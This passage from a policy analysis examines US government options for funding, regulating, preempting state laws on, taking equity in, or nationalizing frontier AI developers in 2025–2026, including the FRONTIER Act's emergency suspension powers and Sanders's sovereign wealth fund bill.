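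On November 18, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios about the issue (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. She suspected that the company was deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that Washington would have to rescue it. She offered little direct evidence of intent, and she overstated one request by saying that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act money for its data centers, when Lehane had proposed it for suppliers of parts and raw materials. Her worry does not depend on intent, though, because a company that owes enough to enough others can become too important to fail without planning to. In January 2026 she asked OpenAI when it would seek or accept federal support, and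 Senator Warren's office (2026) accused it of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public cover its losses.

Sacks had ruled out rescuing AI companies, but the administration lent money to help produce the electricity they use. On the day of Warren's first letter, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years. Such a loan lowers a technology company's costs without making taxpayers responsible for its debts.

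Nvidia later supplied the guarantee Friar had wanted from Washington. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described talks about a guarantee for a $250 billion loan, and the narrower Ohio agreement followed in August. This supports Sacks's view that the market would manage without the government, at least while Nvidia can afford to guarantee its customers' debts.

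OpenAI has also asked the government to buy computing power for government use. In May 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to propose "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centers and operators that the government would control and could use to run frontier models at short notice. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. He gave the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers had run OpenAI's o3 model for national security work.

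Lehane proposed that the government pay to run finished models, so the plan would mainly make the government a larger customer. It could also leave a future administration with some of the secure computing and trained staff needed to train its own model, though training one would take far more of both.

### The Manhattan Project in today's money

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, nearly all of it spent in the three years from 1943. American gross domestic product (GDP) totaled about $650 billion over those three years, so the project took roughly 0.3% of it. American GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, and 0.3% of that is $96 billion a year.

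On the private side, the four largest cloud companies planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending (capex), or money for long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*).

| Spending | Amount per year | Share of GDP at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, average for 1943–45 | About $0.6 billion | 0.3% |
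| The same share of GDP in 2026 | $96 billion | 0.3% |
| Stargate, if the partners had spent $500 billion evenly over four years | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Four largest cloud companies, plans for 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| New AI money for spy agencies, 2026 | $9 billion | 0.03% |
| Genesis Mission, if all federal commitments fell in one year | Over $5 billion | 0.02% |

The four companies planned to spend about seven and a half times as much, relative to the economy, as the government spent on the Manhattan Project. Some of their money goes to other countries, to Amazon's warehouses and to ordinary cloud services. Even if only half of the planned spending went to AI in the United States, it would equal 1.1% of GDP, nearly four times the Manhattan Project's share.

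The two federal figures add up to about $14 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. This total leaves out the Pentagon's drones and other weapons that use AI, as well as anything classified. It may also overstate what Congress has provided, because Lehane described the money for spy agencies as a funding request and some of the Genesis commitments depend on future budgets. The federal total would have to be several times larger to match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and about 50 times larger to match the four companies' spending.

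The government spent its $1.9 billion on one goal under one command, while the $725 billion is spread across four competitors that will use much of their computing to serve customers rather than train new models. High spending alone would not meet Epoch AI's definition of an AI Manhattan project, which requires the government to start and consolidate the effort.

### The stock market listings

In late 2026, investors gave the clearest evidence yet that they will pay for frontier AI. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, and The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors. One company raised $107.3 billion at once, more than a year of Manhattan Project spending would be at the same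 share of today's economy.

At the close of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $1.75 trillion including employees' options and other shares it may still issue. Unlike OpenAI in 2025, it had large revenues to show investors. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

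OpenAI is further from going public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company, then valued at $852 billion, had filed confidentially for an IPO. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*.

A listing would add shareholders who would resist a seizure. It should also make secret government control somewhat harder, because a listed company has to tell its shareholders about events that materially affect its business. But federal law lets the executive branch excuse companies from some accounting rules for national security work.

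Investors could also lose confidence. Orders for Anthropic's shares reached about six times the number available, but the price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close, on a day when the broader market dropped by more than 2%. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as early shareholders become free to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently resigned in what Gulf News called a spy scandal, unsettling a company that guarantees part of OpenAI's financing.

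### Does private money make a state project unnecessary?

Private money has removed one reason for a state project. Only the government would have paid for an atomic bomb in the 1940s, whereas frontier AI has customers and eager investors. Aschenbrenner's expectation that Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power looks less plausible than it did in 2024, because Congress has less need to spend the money and little desire to.

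The rest of his forecast depends much less on funding. He expected private companies to be training models on clusters costing over $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, which meant raising enormous sums before The Project began. Private funding does not provide the secrecy or the government chain of command he wanted, and more private data centers may give spies more targets.

Private financing also makes a takeover harder to detect. If Congress had to pay for The Project, the appropriations would reveal it. But if officials took over a training run on machines companies had already bought, the public cost could be small enough to hide in existing budgets. The lack of large AI appropriations is therefore good evidence that the government is not building a frontier model from scratch, but much weaker evidence about whether officials might direct a company that is building one.

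Debt could also draw the government in. Suppose OpenAI's revenue grows more slowly than its payments:

1. OpenAI tries to give up some of its leases.
2. The landlords look for other tenants. Microsoft took over capacity that OpenAI gave up in Abilene and Narvik, so this may be enough if only OpenAI is in trouble.
3. If the whole industry is cutting back, no tenant appears, and Nvidia has to cover SB Energy's losses in Ohio.
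4. Nvidia's own sales are falling by then, because the same industry buys its chips, so the guarantee is least reliable when SB Energy most needs it.
5. The Treasury has to choose between letting lenders take the losses and rescuing one or more of the companies.

Sacks's argument that other companies would replace a failed one holds only if the chain stops at the second step. It is much less convincing if all five frontier companies lose funding at the same time. But Wingrove pointed out that even then a rescue would be politically difficult, because voters already angry about the cost of living would see their taxes go to some of the world's most valuable companies. The administration would probably want something in return for a rescue, as it did when it took shares in Intel.

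A rescue of this kind could give the government power over an AI company without the alarm about AGI that Aschenbrenner described. But a Treasury that mainly wants its money back has no obvious reason to demand authority over training runs or a copy of the model, and might settle for shares and repayment. A credit crisis would therefore be more likely to make the government a shareholder than to give it control over the company's work, unless a security crisis happened at the same time.

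## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

States can delay frontier developers through permits, and their legislatures have also begun to regulate the models. Since 2025, the White House and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override these state laws. Whether those attempts support Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on what each proposal would put in place of the laws it removed. Skeptics can count the attempts as deregulation, which points away from government control, but if Congress replaced the state laws with federal rules, it would create the single national regulator that closer control of developers would need.

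### Why preemption normally needs Congress

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can override, or preempt, state law by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress gave them. A president's executive order directs federal officials and does not by itself bind the states.

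Congress has passed no general AI law that state laws could conflict with, so a president who dislikes a state's AI law has to sue, withhold money or lobby the legislature. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each federal move on these grounds, writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can still win in court without a federal AI statute, for instance by showing that a state law violates free speech or unduly burdens interstate commerce.

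### The moratorium and the defense bill

House Republicans made the first attempt in the 2025 budget bill. Their provision would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. The bill used a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to provisions that affect the federal budget, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money.

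State lawmakers, state attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected to the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Even so, the vote showed that Congress would not override state laws without replacing them.

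Supporters of preemption tried again later that year through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that gave his officials four kinds of work:

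- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General would create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. She did so on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).
- **Money.** The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws by March 11. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, the part that does not pay for building networks. Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to pass or enforce such laws.
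- **Agency action.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its power to punish deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make a model change truthful answers.
- **Legislation.** Two White House advisers would write a proposal for Congress. It had to spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

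Most of this depended on legal theories that no court had accepted. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but a president has weaker legal authority to add conditions that Congress never approved. The FTC missed its March deadline and on July 1 voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the statement's theory, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had replaced the act by then.

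The administration had more success opposing a Utah bill by letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one, so the letter did him little harm with voters. He plans to bring the proposal back in 2027.

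### What the courts have decided

The Justice Department's main case was against Colorado, whose 2024 law required developers and users of AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the department joined the suit on April 24, 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon as saying the state was forcing companies to build in "woke DEI ideology". The department argued, among other things, that the law's exemption for AI systems that increase diversity allowed unconstitutional discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. A win on that point would have removed one state's rule without giving the federal government any new authority over AI.

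Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the case. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the original law against xAI while a motion was pending, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter law focused on disclosure, which takes effect in 2027. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges. The federal suit was probably not the only cause, since Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

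xAI brought two other cases alone. In California, it is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the result will depend on how strictly the appeals judges apply the First Amendment. If they apply its strictest test, many other disclosure laws could fall, including the states' frontier AI laws. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a broad victory for xAI would also weaken any federal disclosure rule.

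xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. A judge refused on September 4, 2026, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision did not settle the free-speech question, and xAI appealed. By late November, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption.

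### The state laws that went ahead

The federal campaign did not stop the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most regulate particular uses of AI. Three state measures deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models:

- **California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act**, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a safety report with each new model, report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and not punish employees who report dangers.
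- **New York's RAISE Act** imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates a state office to oversee them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.
- **Illinois' SB 315**, which the legislature passed in the spring of 2026, adds independent outside audits to transparency rules like those in the other two states. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the audits its main distinguishing feature.

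California has other laws that affect the same companies. AB 2013 has been in force since January 2026, and since August 2 the California AI Transparency Act has required large providers of image, video and audio generators to label their output and offer a tool that detects it.

None of the three state frontier AI laws lets state officials halt a training run or take a copy of a model. The laws mainly require companies to disclose information, much of it the kind that the federal government stopped requiring when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Since January 2026, California's law has been the closest US substitute for the federal reporting requirement. Federal officials and the public can read much of what companies publish under it.

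### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the proposal Trump had ordered for Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. Under the proposal, states could not penalize developers for crimes that other people committed with their models, but they would keep general laws against fraud, laws that protect children and consumers, and zoning powers over data centers. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

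The White House argued that AI development is interstate by nature and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". This reasoning would support federal regulation of training at least as well as it supports a ban on state regulation. But the White House asked Congress only to make sure that national security agencies understood frontier models and could plan for their dangers. The framework would have taken away states' power to regulate development without giving it to any federal agency.

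Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a different bargain in the Great American AI Act, their discussion draft of June 4. It would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish risk frameworks, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by CAISI-licensed organizations. Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

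The draft also had opponents in both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it turned a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court.

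Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause and introduced a new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it falls outside those three areas.

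The federal duties would grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a risk framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit |
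| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also retain a licensed verifier, with access to internal records, that reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. States would lose the power to regulate the three areas, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had criticized the June draft. She praised the new bill for its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

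The bill did not leave committee. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach known as floor preemption. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), the new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. The current bill will lapse when a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January 2027.

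| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules for developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that officials consider "onerous", if courts agree | A possible disclosure standard | In effect, with no court ruling on preemption |
| White House framework, March 2026 | All regulation of AI development, and other burdensome laws | Existing agencies and industry standards only | A recommendation to Congress |
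| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Risk frameworks, incident reports, audits | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New developer duties in three areas | The same in more detail, plus emergency orders | Not passed |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only weaker state rules | Wider incident reports, and audits of AI that builds AI | Outline only |

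### Whether Washington would gain power

The moratorium, the December order and the White House framework are consistent with the view that federal AI policy was deregulatory. Trump said in 2025 that he wanted "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", according to R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. But in his March proposal he called for a minimal standard and no new regulator, which would have left developers with fewer obligations than they had under California law.

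The FRONTIER Act fits the centralizing reading much better, mainly because of powers outside its preemption clause. Most of the new federal power would come from a section that lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

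An emergency would proceed as follows:

1. A verifier that finds such a danger tells the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. If the danger leaves no time, the company gets no warning.
3. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Courts generally cannot intervene until the Secretary issues a final order.
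4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Aschenbrenner doubted that a regulator could decide in time whether to delay a worrying training run. This bill would let a regulator make nearly the same decision quickly. Companies would also have to report any theft of model weights to the Under Secretary, so the government would learn promptly of the kind of event Aschenbrenner expected to change minds in Washington.

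The power would still meet only part of the IAPS test. Officials could stop a run in an emergency, but a company would not need permission to start one, and the government would not acquire the model. Even so, the act would go significantly further than voluntary testing, and its chief Republican sponsor supports preemption. The skeptics' claim that federal policy is moving away from public control is therefore stronger for the White House than for Congress.

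The federal government could gain this power without overriding the states. Trahan's rewrite would add to federal oversight while leaving stronger state laws in place, and nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act would stop federal officials from suspending a model. State rules take up companies' money and staff time, but they are not much of an obstacle to a federal takeover because Congress could override any that got in the way. The states' success in defending their laws is therefore weak evidence about the odds of The Project.

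The companies have their own reasons to prefer a single set of national rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A developer that already publishes safety plans for California gains from a national rule that binds its competitors and replaces several state rules. At a Broadband Breakfast event on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted a consistent national approach. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reported Fiefia's objection to a three-year freeze, that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

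CCIA has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Industry support for national rules makes a federal regulator more likely, but the companies are asking for predictable duties and would be much less receptive to an official who could direct their training runs.

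The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other attempt. This would make it harder for a president to shut down a training run over safety fears by invoking a broad older law such as the Defense Production Act. But a president who restricted private training for another reason, such as winning a race with China or keeping secrets from its spies, could argue that the clause did not apply. The clause also would not cover an order to build a model or hand one over, since that would not restrict the company's work. Aschenbrenner's case for a takeover rested on competition with China and the threat of its spies, so the bill would not block most of the path he described.

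## Proposals for the government to own part of AI companies

The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a dangerous model without owning any of the company that built it. In 2026 Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders discussed giving the public shares in AI companies, with or without a say in how the companies are run. Public shareholding would be a step toward a takeover if it gave officials authority over training or a claim on the finished models. That depends on the terms of the shares, and the Trump administration had already tried several kinds of terms with other companies.

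### Intel, U.S. Steel and the chip sales to China

In August 2025 the government bought 433.3 million new Intel shares, 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, about $4 below the market price that day. The government had already awarded Intel this money for chipmaking, so Congress did not vote on the purchase.

The terms gave the government very little say. It received no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly all matters. It also received a warrant, an option to buy up to another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip factories falls below 51%. The warrant makes selling the factories more expensive for the other shareholders. The stake has done very well as an investment. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*,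 it was worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off in Intel's shares cut it to roughly $41 billion.

The government got more power over U.S. Steel without paying for it. Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in June 2025 on the condition that the government receive a golden share, a single share with veto rights over certain decisions. The President can stop the company from moving its headquarters or production abroad and from closing certain plants, and he can appoint one director. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the Commerce Secretary objected.

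In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China in return for export licenses. In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25% import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The arrangement gives the government income but no shares and no influence over what anyone trains. It also suggests that officials will sometimes trade a security restriction for money, which fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government will take charge of AI out of fear of China.

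The portfolio has grown quickly since then. Mint counted 43 deals involving shares or warrants and cited a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that they had cost around $30 billion. Another research group had counted $10 billion in February. Many of the deals combine shares with loans or supply agreements, and analysts told Mint that some of these structures rest on untested legal authority.

### The talks of June 2026

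In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing a stake with Sam Altman for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares.

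The news outlet NOTUS reported on June 4 that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government taking stakes in them. Trump confirmed the next day that his team would look into it. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The early reports did not specify the size of the stakes and said the details were still changing.

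Trump's reasons were about money and voters, at least in public. Lichtenberg describes pressure from Trump's own supporters, including months of attacks on AI companies by Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast and polls showing their growing unease about AI. Asked about Sanders's plan, Trump said that his voters' economic views and those of Sanders's voters "aren't that far apart", according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Aschenbrenner had instead expected alarm about espionage and superweapons to bring the government in.

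The companies were more willing to share money than control. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites an early July Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting every leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds. An industry-wide gift would leave OpenAI no worse off against its rivals and weaken the objection that officials would favor the companies they partly own. Anthropic stayed out of the June proposal, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026). But *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (Associated Press, 2026) described Anthropic as open to similar ideas because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about universal basic income. Support for basic income does not necessarily mean a company wants the government as a shareholder.

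Objections on the right came from inside and outside the administration. David Sacks attacked the idea on the day Trump endorsed it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later objected to a stake in Nvidia. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that a referee with a stake in some of the teams could hurt their competitors. He called the policy "antithetical to free enterprise" and noted that it had happened under the Republicans. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, worried instead that foreigners would distrust a partly state-owned American AI company the way Americans distrust China's Huawei.

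Marcus's objection applies even to nonvoting shares, because foreign customers can't easily check how much influence a government has over a company. The objection could also matter to officials, who want allies to buy American AI.

### Sanders's 50% tax

Sanders announced his plan in early June and released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts. Companies would issue new shares until the public owned half, and the government would receive part of any later issue to keep its stake at 50%.

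The tax would reach well beyond the frontier developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) names Tesla, Nvidia and Dell among the companies it would cover, because the definition includes data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies that have both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would have come to about $0.9 trillion at their mid-2026 valuations, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other businesses.

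A 5% yearly payout on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American per year (Reason's headline wrongly says per month). Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing if AI valuations collapsed. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payments would shrink as the shares lost value. Reason argues that the tax itself would lower the companies' value.

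The provisions on control are much more ambitious than anything Trump or Altman suggested:

- A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would use all the voting and governance rights that come with the shares. The President would nominate its members from names supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them.
- The commission would appoint directors to each company's board in proportion to the public's stake, which means about half of them.
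- Those directors could vote only to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability or financial solvency, even when this hurt the other shareholders.
- Company bylaws could not prevent the new shares, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*.

Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. This sounds close to deciding when training stops, but the commission would be poorly suited to The Project. Its directors would have to promote competition among AI companies, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge. Beating China is not among the goals they could vote for. The President would choose commissioners from other people's lists, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one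 party, so the commission would not be part of a White House chain of command.

Mollenkamp (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republicans in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes hearings more likely. A bill that compels companies to hand over half their shares would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump's signature.

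### From July to December

By early December 2026, the talks had not led to an announced government stake in a frontier developer. Meanwhile, the government kept buying shares in chip, mineral, energy and quantum computing companies. CBS News' account of the 41 companies in the portfolio mentions Intel, U.S. Steel and several mining firms but no company that trains frontier models.

Delay has made a donation more expensive for the companies. A 5% gift from Anthropic would have been worth about $48 billion at its June valuation and about $64 billion at the end of its first day of trading in November. It would also now dilute public investors, who bought their shares when no such plan was in place.

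By late November Trump's attention had moved to Nvidia. He holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures, an obvious conflict of interest for critics to attack. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments. DeHaven expects that in 2027 the new Democratic majorities will investigate the government's stakes. Some Democrats have already asked for documents on the mining deals to find out whether ownership affects permits and other official decisions.

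### Bills that mention nationalization

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would have the Energy Department develop options for government oversight "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures" if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Apart from the last condition, this definition is close to what many people call AGI, so planning could begin well before AI became much smarter than any human.

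The bill would not authorize the government to nationalize anything. The Energy Secretary would write up options and send Congress a plan within 360 days, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on it. The immediate powers are narrower:

1. Anyone developing a model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train must join a federal testing program.
2. The developer must hand over code, training data and model weights when the Secretary asks for them to carry out the program.
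3. A developer that does not comply may not release the model, and pays at least $1 million for each day of violation.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called this "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted in Reason (2025). But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that had done badly. The Secretary's leverage would be delay, since the bill sets no limit on how much material officials may request before a developer counts as compliant. The ban applies only to releasing a model outside the company, so a developer could go on training and using it internally.

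The request for weights comes closer to meeting the two-part test, because it could give the government a copy of a frontier model. But the government would hold the copy to evaluate it, and the two-part test requires that officials be free to use the model as they wish.

Supporters of strict AI controls welcomed the mention of nationalization. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, took it as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill beyond referring it to committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

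Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar program in a much larger discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on March 18, 2026. Her version has the same name, department and 90-day setup deadline as Hawley and Blumenthal's, so she very probably took it from them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected that the draft would direct the Energy Department to study nationalizing AI labs. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Blackburn's Senate office, describes the testing program without mentioning nationalization, which suggests that she did not think it would attract support for the bill.

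Blackburn had worked with the White House on the draft, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). But the White House released its own framework two days later and asked for no new regulator, so the draft is poor evidence of what the administration wanted.

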